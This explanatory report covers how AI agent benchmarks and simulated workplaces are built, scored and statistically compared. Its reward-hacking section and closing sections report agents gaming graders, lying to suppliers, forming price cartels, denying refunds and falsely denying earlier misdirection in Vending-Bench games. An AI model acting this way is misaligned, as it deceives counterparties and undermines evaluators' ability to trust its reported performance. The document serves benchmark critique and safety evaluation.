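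Automatic generation can reduce the cost of building simulated workplaces. *AutoBuddy* (2026) describes a generator that starts from a short specification of a business, its size and its systems. A language model expands this into a company profile, and the generator adds positions with dated roles and access rights, followed by events. Ordinary code then works out the correct result from the rules that apply. For example, an AI laboratory may have a rule that staff can compare training runs only if the runs used the same data. When three runs finish, the code can determine which comparisons are allowed without relying on a language model's judgment.

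Generating tasks takes less work than vetting them, however. Coding agents produced 3,354 candidate tasks for CoworkerBench, an automatic filter passed 510 to the researchers, and they accepted 100 after at least two weeks of revisions. They also needed outside reviewers and 54 professionals to check the results. The researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed, which may make those four look weaker than models that weren't used to select tasks.

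A cheaper option is to have a language model simulate the whole company as the agent works, but the model must track the company's records accurately. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models could do this. Each model received the current records, a tool request and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the records. A program then compared the prediction with what happened when the code ran.

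The models were right at least 99% of the time when the records should have stayed the same, but only 10% to 23% of the time when something should have changed. Changes are difficult because one action often has several effects. Cancelling a hotel booking, for example, might also release the room, start a refund and remove loyalty points. When there were five or more changes, GPT-5.4 got all of them right in 12% of cases.

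The agent often couldn't have detected the error. On actions that required three or more changes, four of the models predicted the tool's reply exactly in at least half of the cases where they got the records wrong. An agent would read that the cancellation had succeeded and keep working, even though the company's records were now wrong. A grader that checked those records could then fail an agent that had done everything correctly, as happened with the missing database specialist in OccuBench.

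These figures probably understate what models can do, because Liu and colleagues ran the models without extended reasoning for the main results and required an exact match, even for values such as clock times that no model could predict from the code. But even a much higher success rate would be too low for a test with hundreds of actions per day. Ordinary software should therefore keep the records, while language models write the background material and play the people. In CoworkerBench, changing the model that played the colleagues had no significant effect on three agents' scores across 30 tasks, so playing people seems a safer role for a model than keeping records.

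### Whether this is just a longer narrow test

An open-ended job graded by a checklist still differs from a narrow skill test, because the agent doesn't see the list. In CoworkerBench, the agent starts with a position, a name and a folder of background material, and has to discover its duties from messages and company rules.

SWE-CoWork directly measures what this adds. Its agents start with a short handover note and have to collect the requirements from colleagues and records. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right person but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because it didn't follow up when someone put off answering. When Xuan gave two other models the full requirements at the start, as an ordinary coding test would, they passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests. Finding out what to build was therefore an obstacle, but removing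 it didn't change the share of assignments they completed.

The checklist still limits what the test can reward. An agent that finds a cheaper supplier or improves a bad procedure gets no credit unless the designers put that on the checklist, whereas in Vending-Bench a good idea can raise the balance. Fable 5.2 also failed only 17 of ORGWorld's 56 days in the first published results, so the benchmark may soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models.

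*WorkWorlds* (2026) objects that in earlier simulated workplaces, including TheAgentCompany, each task creates or resets its own environment. The company contains only the systems and data that the tasks need, without the past operations that a real one would have. Because of the resets, an agent never has to keep a promise it made a month earlier. *WorkWorlds* instead describes a company that its designers built before they wrote the tasks.

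## Does the score measure the ability it names?

Making a simulated company more realistic doesn't settle what the score means. Backlund and Petersson built Vending-Bench to measure whether an agent stays coherent over a long time, and SWE-bench is meant to test whether models can fix real bugs. For both kinds of test, we need to ask what could change the score while the named ability stays the same.

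Test designers often don't address whether a score measures the ability it names. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. They recorded what ability each benchmark's designers claimed to measure, what tasks and scoring they used, and what they concluded. A benchmark can go wrong at any of these steps. For example, AIME is a mathematics contest that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers.

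About 78% of the articles defined the ability, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately. The review stops at 2024, before Vending-Bench and most current agent tests, but its advice to measure only the named ability still applies to them.

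### An invented economy

Epoch AI says Vending-Bench 2 measures whether an agent can stay coherent and run a business profitably. These are two abilities, because an agent could stay coherent all year and still overpay every supplier.

How much each skill contributes to the balance depends on numbers that a language model made up. In the earlier soda example, the elasticity was −1.5, and finding the best retail price raised daily profit by only 2%. With an elasticity of −0.5, the best price would be $3.50 and would raise profit by 56%, from $10.00 to $15.63. The same pricing skill would therefore earn an agent far more in the second economy.

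*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) criticises Vending-Bench for its invented prices and demand. It also points out that an agent can manipulate a supplier played by a language model. An agent might get a low price by confusing the supplier's model, a skill that would not help with a real wholesaler. The simulation in *E-Commerce Bench* has 6,886 products and 576 suppliers based on data from the Chinese shopping sites Taobao and Tmall. Fixed rules decide every price and concession, and a language model only puts the decisions into words.

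Fixed rules make the test easier to repeat and harder to manipulate, but they don't make it realistic, because the designers invented the bargaining rules too. The real product data is a clearer improvement.

Fan and colleagues also score several skills separately, and their results show that a model's final balance is a poor measure of each one. GPT-5.6 Sol made the most money of the 18 models, turning ¥100,000 into about ¥1.43 million, but ranked 16th at avoiding fraudulent suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud but finished near the middle on profit. Sixteen of the models showed no clear sign of negotiating lower prices when they bought the same item from the same honest supplier again. The best learner was a model from Alibaba, where most of the team works, so that result needs an outside check.

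### When only money counts

Because Vending-Bench 2 counts only the final balance, an agent can raise its score by refusing refunds or by lying to a supplier about a rival's offer. An honest agent may therefore score lower than a dishonest one with the same business skill.

Honest agents don't always lose, however. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about games between the two models. Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used clean tactics and won. Altman has an obvious interest in this comparison, though he was citing Andon Labs' results. The case doesn't show that honesty never reduces earnings, since GPT-5.5 might have earned more by cheating. A balance alone can't distinguish what an agent can do from what it is willing to do. Designers could report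 dishonest acts next to the balance, or fail a run for them, as ORGWorld does for prohibited actions.

### Simulated customers and real ones

Many narrow tests also use language models to play people. Two studies from 2026 checked how much this matters by having real people play the customer on τ-bench.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customer across all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2. It succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people, but its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

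The simulated customers were easier to serve than real ones. A real customer might start by asking for help with a return under the name Sarah, whereas a simulated one tends to give a full name, email address, order number and date. About 29% of people's messages were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% of GPT-4o's. The agent therefore had less practice dealing with impatience and missing details. In a small experiment, Zhou and colleagues tried to fix this with a prompt based on their findings. The prompt made GPT-5-mini more humanlike in some ways but less so overall.

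*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested an older agent, GPT-4o, on 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks. There were three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from those the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to those it had passed in all five, so the simulated average was 50% by design. With human participants in the United States, the average was 45.2%.

The gap is small overall but larger for some groups of tasks. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks it had never passed in simulation, and with only 39.0% on tasks it had passed in 60% of simulated runs. Chance probably explains part of this pattern. An agent with a true success rate of 30% on a task will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time, so some of the tasks that looked impossible may just have had unlucky runs.

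The agent also did better with some groups than others, succeeding with 50.6% of white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 people. A test that uses one simulated customer cannot measure this difference.

These studies are good evidence that a 75% success rate with simulated customers doesn't mean a 75% success rate with people. They don't show that simulated customers put agents in the wrong order, because each study relied mainly on one agent. If simulation adds ten points to every agent's score, the ranking is still correct. But if one agent is unusually good at getting details out of vague customers, simulated customers who volunteer everything will hide its advantage. Zhou and colleagues suggest having people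 repeat a small, varied set of the tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

Zhou and colleagues also asked participants whether the agent had completed the task, and the answers were almost unrelated to τ-bench's automatic score. Participants judged 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, but only about 67% of the passed ones. The automatic score may still be right, since a customer may be delighted with a refund that the shop's policy forbids, or annoyed when the agent correctly refuses one. Errors in τ-bench's tasks may also contribute to the mismatch. But a company that cares about customer satisfaction can't rely on the automatic score instead of asking customers.

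### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench uses real bug reports and no simulated customer. Even so, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the 500-task SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flawed tasks. It had at least six software engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

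In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the hidden tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. For example, one set of tests requires a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the bug report, so a model that fixes the bug with a function of any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the report. One report describes a single problem in a mathematics program, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

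The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, so an agent that solved all but these would score about 84%. But *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI coding research, lists a score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, which means the model must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty tasks. Some of those passes may be good guesses, since a model that has learned a project's style might choose the same function name as its programmers, and others may come from memorization.

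OpenAI found direct evidence of such memory. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the report didn't mention, and the model recalled in its reasoning that a later version of the software had added it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce exact details of some tasks or their solutions. This shows that the models had seen some of the answers in training, but not how much this raised their scores, so there is no simple way to correct old scores.

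OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder leaks. Claude Fable 5 scores 95.0% on Verified and 80.0% on Pro, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 88.6% and 69.2%. Pro is also a harder test, so *Vibe Coding* goes too far in treating these gaps as the scale of inflation. The models' order is more stable than their scores. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, gives 87.6% and 64.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, and 80.8% and 53.4% for Opus 4.6, so all four Claude models rank in the same order on both tests. Leaks may distort comparisons between different companies' models more, because those models trained on different data.

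Pro has faults too. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, describe a Pro task whose tests require log messages to use exact wording that the instructions never specify. By mid-2026, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had replaced Pro in its indices with DeepSWE, a set of 113 problems from private code. Keeping problems private reduces the risk of leaks but makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty tests.

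Training on similar tasks is harder to judge than leaked answers, because practice can produce real skill. Qwen3.8-27B's nine-point gain on ThinkingBox-Bench came from such training. Testing the trained model on a different company's office tasks would help show what it had learned. If the gain disappeared, the model had mostly learned skills specific to the test. Open-ended worlds have the same problem, since developers could also train models on simulated shops.

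### Obstacles that have nothing to do with ability

Some faults in a benchmark can only lower agents' scores. Shi and colleagues reviewed some of the hardest tasks from more than 30 benchmarks and rejected about a third as broken rather than difficult. In their version of Gaia2, for example, the program never sent the simulated events that the grader was waiting for, so every agent ran out of time on the four tasks the reviewers checked. The share of broken tasks in whole benchmarks is probably much lower, because the review selected hard tasks, and a task that no agent can pass looks hard.

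The score also depends on the program around the model. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that scores for the same models rose significantly in February 2026, when Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits.

Whether a CAPTCHA is a flaw in a test depends on the ability the test names. If a company wants to know whether an agent can buy a train ticket today without help, CAPTCHAs are part of the task. If the test is meant to show whether an agent can understand and operate a website, they only make the score less accurate. Kapoor and colleagues note that the frequency of CAPTCHAs has affected scores on web benchmarks, and that when such a problem is found in the logs, a benchmark's designers can do little except release a new version, which may take months.

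### Do simulated worlds rank models differently?

Another way to check validity is to compare tests. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, recommends borrowing methods from psychology, where researchers expect tests of the same trait to agree with each other more than with tests of different traits. If Vending-Bench put models in the same order as SWE-bench, evaluators would not need to pay for a simulated year just to rank them, though the simulation would still be useful for finding faults.

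Most benchmarks rank models similarly. Epoch AI compared the rankings from 15 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in agent tests. They ran eight models on 54 benchmarks and found that 12 were enough to approximate the rankings on all the others.

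This agreement partly depends on which models people compare. Almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019, so Epoch AI warns that test scores tend to correlate strongly when the models span a long period. Kearns found that the main factor in an older collection of scores looked like a stand-in for model size rather than any particular ability.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) asks models to forecast events in simulated worlds. Across 18 models, its scores had a correlation of 0.90 with scores on a real forecasting benchmark, but Epoch AI's general index of model capability correlated with the real benchmark almost as strongly, at 0.89. With general capability held fixed, the simulation's correlation fell to 0.59, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.88. The simulation may measure forecasting in particular, but 18 models are too few to be sure.

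Some evidence suggests that simulated workplaces measure something beyond general capability. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single factor accounts for about half of the variation in scores. Claude models score highly on a second, much weaker factor, which gives its largest weight to TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace. But this factor is only borderline statistically significant, and it also gives large weights to ordinary computer-use tests. It may reflect how Anthropic trains its models for agent work in general rather than anything specific to simulation.

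Epoch AI's write-up gives no correlation for Vending-Bench. Individual reversals, such as Claude Opus 4.7 earning more than Opus 4.8 despite scoring lower on both versions of SWE-bench, prove little because people notice the surprising pairs and ignore the rest. A reliable comparison needs many models, all tested on both benchmarks. With only nine models, a correlation of 0.73 would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.9.

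A low correlation would also be hard to interpret, because noise lowers correlations too. A standard approximation is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Reliability here is the correlation between two repeats of the same test. Suppose a simulated business has a reliability of 0.6 and a coding test has 0.9. Even if they measure the same ability, their scores will correlate at only √(0.6 × 0.9), or about 0.73.

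Scoring rules can also change how agents rank. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compares two tests of how well agents speed up code. The tests' rankings of eight submissions had a correlation of only 0.452. Applying a scoring rule like the second test's to the first test's results raised the correlation to 0.762, although the agents' work was the same. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that when designers made SWE-bench Verified's tests stricter, the new ranking of 30 agents had a correlation of 0.79 with the old one. Two tests of the same skill can therefore disagree about as much as tests of different skills usually do.

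Andon Labs could separate a distinct ability from noise by splitting each model's simulated years into two halves and ranking the models on each. If the two rankings matched each other much more closely than either matched the rankings from coding tests, Vending-Bench would be measuring something that coding tests miss. This might be long-term coherence, but it might also be training in business skills or a willingness to deceive suppliers. Rerunning the models with a prompt that forbids deception would show how much the ranking depends on deception.

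## Can the result be scored cheaply and reliably?

A program scores a simulated year on Vending-Bench 2 by reading the final balance of the agent's account, so the score requires no judgment and anyone who checks it gets the same figure. But the balance leaves out a great deal, and it varies so much between runs that five runs may not be enough to show which model is better.

### Six ways to grade a run

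The table compares the main graders. It covers the cost of grading alone, because the agent has to do the work whichever method follows.

| Grader | Cost of grading | What it misses | What can fool it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden tests | Very little per run, once people have checked the tests | Bugs that no test covers | Code that passes the tests without fixing the problem |
| Comparison of final records | Very little per run, once designers have worked out the correct result | Anything that leaves no record, such as a false statement to a customer | An idle agent, if the correct result is no change |
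| Bank balance | Almost nothing | How the agent made its money, or why it failed | A weakness in the simulated market |
| Model as judge | A model call for each question | Mistakes that look like good work | Confident wording, or text aimed at the judge |
| Expert review | Often hours of a specialist's time per run | Faults outside the expert's field | Polished writing that hides weak evidence |
| Log analysis | Hours or weeks, though software can help | Anything the agent did not write down | Misleading notes or reasoning |

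If an expert charged $100 an hour and spent an hour on each run, grading one model's 10,140 runs on ThinkingBox-Bench would cost about $1 million. A program can compare the records for almost nothing.

### Credit for doing nothing

Cheap graders can make basic mistakes. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave τ-bench's airline tasks to an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of them, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

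τ-bench deliberately includes some impossible tasks. For example, a customer might ask to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, but so does an agent that never reads the request. If the reply doesn't have to contain any particular information, both parts of the score are 1 in either case. A score of 50% on this test is therefore much closer to what an agent would get by doing nothing than it looks.

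Zhu and colleagues used faults like this to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which centres on two conditions. Task validity requires that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure. Outcome validity requires that an agent passes if and only if it completed the task. The airline test breaks the first condition, and a coding test that accepts a wrong patch breaks the second. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

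Scoring errors in benchmarks have ranged from small to huge. Faulty text matching raised scores on WebArena by 5.2%. KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast code for graphics chips, overstated their success by 31 percentage points because its checks covered too narrow a range of inputs. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing a single job.

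Even small scoring errors matter when models' scores are close. Zhu and colleagues cite research that found that the tests for 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks were too weak to catch wrong patches. They report that 24% of the top 50 places on its leaderboard were wrong because of such weaknesses.

Some precautions in the checklist take little effort. Designers can write a program that solves each task, which proves that a solution exists. They can also look for odd patterns in early results, since an agent that passes only the hard tasks may have found a shortcut. Running an agent that does nothing would be another easy check.

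Audits from 2026 suggest that designers need to keep checking their benchmarks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) argues that one round of human review is not enough, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. Experts applied Zhu and colleagues' checklist by hand, whereas *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes software that applies the same set of checks to many kinds of benchmark.

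Graders can also fail good work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) re-examines 150 runs that five benchmarks marked as failures, and separates the agents' own mistakes from grading errors and broken tasks. Because it starts from failures, this method can't find runs that were wrongly marked as passes. An evaluator who wants to know whether a score is too high or too low has to sample both passes and failures.

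### Checking the steps, or asking a judge

For most tasks, Microsoft advises against checking every step the agent took to prevent undeserved passes, because this rejects valid solutions. In the quiet-room task, a grader that required one fixed sequence of tool calls would fail an agent that completed the request but opened the support ticket first, skipped an unnecessary look at the guest's profile, or repeated a lookup after a temporary error. ThinkingBox therefore checks tool calls only when a task requires or forbids a specific action.

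A language model can judge requirements that can't be checked cleanly against a database value, but Microsoft asks it only narrow questions, such as the one about room availability. Broader questions are riskier. In Barres and colleagues' test, most of the models approved most of the failed workdays.

A judge's errors also distort the gaps between agents. Suppose a judge passes 95% of good runs and 20% of bad ones. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20, or 80%, while one that succeeds 50% of the time scores 57.5%. The judge's errors therefore shrink a 30-point gap to 22.5 points. More runs would make the measurement more precise but wouldn't remove this error, so the checklist calls for evidence of a judge's accuracy, self-consistency and agreement with people.

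Experts can notice faults that nobody thought to write a check for. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports on six models that Epoch AI tested on tasks from its own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its general capability index. An employer may find that judgement more useful than a percentage, but it rests on one organisation's standard. Experts also disagree with each other, as the two NeurIPS committees did.

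### What a balance hides

Scoring by bank balance avoids several of these problems, because there is no hidden test that might be too strict and no judge that an agent could persuade. But the balance doesn't show why an agent did badly. Claude Fable 5.2 finished 12th on Vending-Bench 2 with $9,628. According to 新智元, it bargained weakly and placed only small orders, so it didn't qualify for wholesale prices. A developer who wants to improve the model has to get this information from the logs.

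Scoring by balance can also reward inactivity, much as τ-bench did. In early results from Make Me a Million-Bench, Andon Labs' test with real money, the five businesses run by OpenAI's models had made no sales and lost an average of $89. Anthropic's five had made 11 sales but lost an average of $203, so they rank lower by balance. Vending-Bench 2's daily fee partly protects against this problem.

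An agent's balance is easy to score, but explaining how the agent earned it can take as much work as an expert review. Someone has to read thousands of messages and make judgment calls. For example, a false price in an e-mail could be a lie or a memory error. Andon Labs counts it as a lie only if the true price was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number.

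### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, without doing the task. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes an AI system that searched ten popular benchmarks for opportunities to do this. It found ways to get nearly perfect scores on nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Programs grade most of these tests, so an automated grader can still be easy to cheat.

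This shows what an agent could do if it looked for weaknesses, not how often agents have cheated to get their published scores. The evidence from ordinary runs is mixed. CRUX's research agents showed no significant reward hacking, but both coding agents run by Papailiopoulos and collaborators did.

Designers can reduce the risk by keeping the agent away from the correct answers and anything else the grader relies on. They can also read the logs of surprisingly good runs. Neither precaution eliminates the risk, because designers may not know which part of the system is weak until an agent exploits it.

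Reward hacking is harder to define in a simulated business such as Vending-Bench than on a coding test, where an evaluator can at least check whether the bug is gone. An agent that tricks a simulated supplier into a low price has exploited a flaw in the simulation, but it has also followed its instruction to maximise its balance. The designers therefore have to decide which profits are legitimate.

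### Is GPT-6 Astra really ahead of Claude Opus 5?

Even perfect grading can't remove the effect of luck on scores. In September 2026, Andon Labs' leaderboard listed GPT-6 Astra at $15,515 ± $1,074 and Claude Opus 5 at $11,182 ± $2,094, with five runs each. The leaderboard has no definition of "±", and the interpretation of these figures depends on what it means.

The margin could be a standard deviation, which describes how much single runs differ, or a standard error, which describes how much the average would typically change if someone repeated the whole set of runs. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so with five runs it is less than half as large.

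To compare two averages, we need the standard error of the gap between them:

SE of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

If the published margins are standard errors, the standard error of the gap is √(1,074² + 2,094²), or about $2,353, and Astra's lead of $4,333 is 1.8 standard errors. If they are standard deviations, we first divide each by √5. The standard error of the gap falls to about $1,052, and the lead is 4.1 standard errors.

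With many runs, a gap of about 2 standard errors is significant at the usual 5% level. With five runs per model, the margins are themselves rough estimates, so the gap has to be about 2.45 standard errors. On the first reading, the 95% confidence interval for Astra's lead runs from about −$1,400 to $10,100, so Opus 5 could be the better model. On the second reading, it runs from about $1,800 to $6,900, so Astra is clearly ahead.

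The best available clue is that Andon Labs says the error bars in *Blueprint-Bench 2*, its test of spatial reasoning, are standard errors. It probably uses the same convention for Vending-Bench 2, in which case five runs do not establish that Astra is better than Opus 5. This is a guess, since conventions differ even between leaderboards of the same kind. The error bars on Princeton HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard*, for instance, show the lowest and highest runs. A checklist for researchers, reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), includes stating whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, and one line explaining the error bars would settle the question for Vending-Bench 2.

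Smaller leads are even less certain. Andon Labs said Grok 4.7 was the first Grok model to beat the newest Claude Opus. Grok 4.7's average was $1,302 higher than Claude Opus 5.5's over six runs each, but Andon Labs gave no margins of error. If these models vary about as much as the others near the top of the leaderboard, the gap is roughly 0.8 standard errors on one reading of "±" and 1.8 on the other, too small in either case to show that Grok is better.

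### The same question on 500 coding tasks

Suppose one agent solves 80% of 500 coding tasks and another solves 75%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a pass-or-fail test as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. This is 1.79 percentage points for the first agent and 1.94 for the second. The standard error of the gap is 2.64 points, so the 5-point lead is 1.9 standard errors, just short of statistical significance.

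This calculation wastes information, because both agents attempted the same tasks. Some tasks are easy for both and some are too hard for both, and neither group helps to show which agent is better. Suppose both agents solve 350 tasks and both fail 75. The first agent alone solves another 50, and the second alone solves another 25. The comparison now depends on how those 75 tasks split. Miller's formula for paired results is:

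SE of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two agents' results across tasks, about 0.58 in this example. Pairing reduces the standard error from 2.64 points to 1.72, so the same 5-point lead is now 2.9 standard errors. It needs no extra testing, but it does require the results for each task, so developers should publish those as well as the averages.

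An agent tends to pass or fail related tasks together, so 500 related tasks provide weaker evidence than 500 unrelated ones. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading test, which asks many questions about each passage. SWE-bench's tasks come from only 12 projects, so its usual margins of error may also be too small.

The top entry on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, scored 83.8% ± 1.2 points with five attempts per task. The benchmark has 89 tasks, according to *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, so the entry made 445 attempts. Even if all the attempts were independent, the standard error would be about 1.7 points. The published margin is smaller, so it probably covers only random variation between attempts at the same tasks. If so, allowing for the choice of tasks would raise it to about 3 points.

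### How many simulated years are enough?

An evaluator can estimate in advance how many runs a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap at the 5% significance level, the approximate number is:

runs per model = 15.7 × (standard deviation / gap)²

The typical margin among the top ten models on Vending-Bench 2 is about $1,260. This could be the standard deviation or the standard error over five runs, in which case the standard deviation is about $2,800. The table shows what each reading implies, with fees calculated from Astra's published cost of $810 per run.

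| True gap | Runs per model if "±" is a standard deviation | Runs per model if "±" is a standard error | Fees for one model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $3,000 | 3 | 14 | $2,430 or $11,340 |
| $2,000 | 7 | 31 | $5,670 or $25,110 |
| $1,000 | 25 | 124 | $20,250 or $100,440 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when that number is very small, so an evaluator should add one or two runs to the lowest figures. Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. Five runs can show that one model earns far more than another, but they can't reliably rank models whose earnings are $1,000 apart.

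By the same standard, detecting the 5-point gap between the coding agents would take about 1,090 tasks without pairing, or 460 with it. A simulated business has no separate tasks to pair. Designers could give two models the same weather and random changes in demand, which would remove some noise, but the businesses would soon diverge as the agents bought different goods.

### What the runs cost

Published fees for a simulated year overlap with those for a whole coding benchmark.

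| Test | What the fee covers | Fee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vending-Bench 2, GPT-6 Sol | One simulated year | $104 |
| Vending-Bench 2, Claude Opus 5.5 | One simulated year | $476 |
| Vending-Bench 2, GPT-6 Astra | One simulated year | $810 |
| Terminal-Bench, cheapest entry | Five attempts at every task | $134 |
| Terminal-Bench, most expensive entry | Five attempts at every task | $2,059 |
| CORE-Bench Hard, some models from early 2025 | One attempt at every task | About $3 to $81 |

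Fees depend heavily on the model and can vary between runs. CORE-Bench Hard tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Princeton HAL lists an average cost of $81 for two runs of DeepSeek R1 on this benchmark, but one run cost about $35 and the other about $128.

Andon Labs says that a model averages 60 to 100 million tokens "in output" during a simulated year, while Backlund and Petersson reported more than 20 million tokens per run for the original version. For Astra, the newer figure can't refer only to text the model writes. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Astra's price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At that rate, 60 to 100 million output tokens would cost $3,000 to $5,000, and $810 would buy only about 16 million even if input were free.

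The figure is more plausible if it includes the text that the model reads, since an agent rereads much of its history at every step. A run with 55 million input tokens and 5 million output tokens would cost about $800. Andon Labs calculates its fees without the caching discount on text that the model has already processed. For Astra that discount is 90%, so an evaluator who used caching could pay well under $810.

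The larger difference is in how much evidence the money buys. Five simulated years of Vending-Bench with Astra cost $4,050 at the published rate, about twice as much as the most expensive Terminal-Bench entry, and provide five attempts at running one business. The Terminal-Bench entry covers 445 attempts at 89 different tasks, at $4.63 per attempt.

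## Do agents behave in a simulation as they do in reality?

The thousands of messages from a simulated year record how an agent treated its suppliers, customers and rivals as well as what it earned. Evaluators therefore use simulated worlds both to measure what an agent can do and to observe how it chooses to act. Inferring real-world conduct from a simulation requires the extra assumption that the agent either believes the simulation is real or acts the same way regardless. An agent that talks a supplier down to a wholesale price has shown that it can bargain, whatever it believes about the supplier. But if it lied to get that price, the lie shows how it would treat a real supplier only if the assumption holds.

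### A year of cartels and invented quotes

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel in Vending-Bench Arena, where rival agents can e-mail each other. Futurism reported that the price of bottled water rose to $3. Opus 4.6 also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, the model also avoided paying refunds.

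By May, Anthropic's models seemed to be improving. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than earlier models, and that Andon Labs found no deception. But in June, Claude Fable 5 went back to lying to suppliers about rival offers. It also started every cartel in five Arena games, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

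The July games matched Claude Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), the agents knew that their rivals were AI models but saw them only under human names. They could complain to "management", which always replied that it might or might not act, but it never acted.

Each agent paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. After the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the lower price, Sol asked management to punish Opus for breaking the agreement.

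Across all the games, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds across six games. It noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, but later proposed price floors. The Japanese site TechFeed points out that Anthropic had just described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models. Anthropic's description and the game results could both be correct, since a model can be honest with its users and still lie to a simulated competitor.

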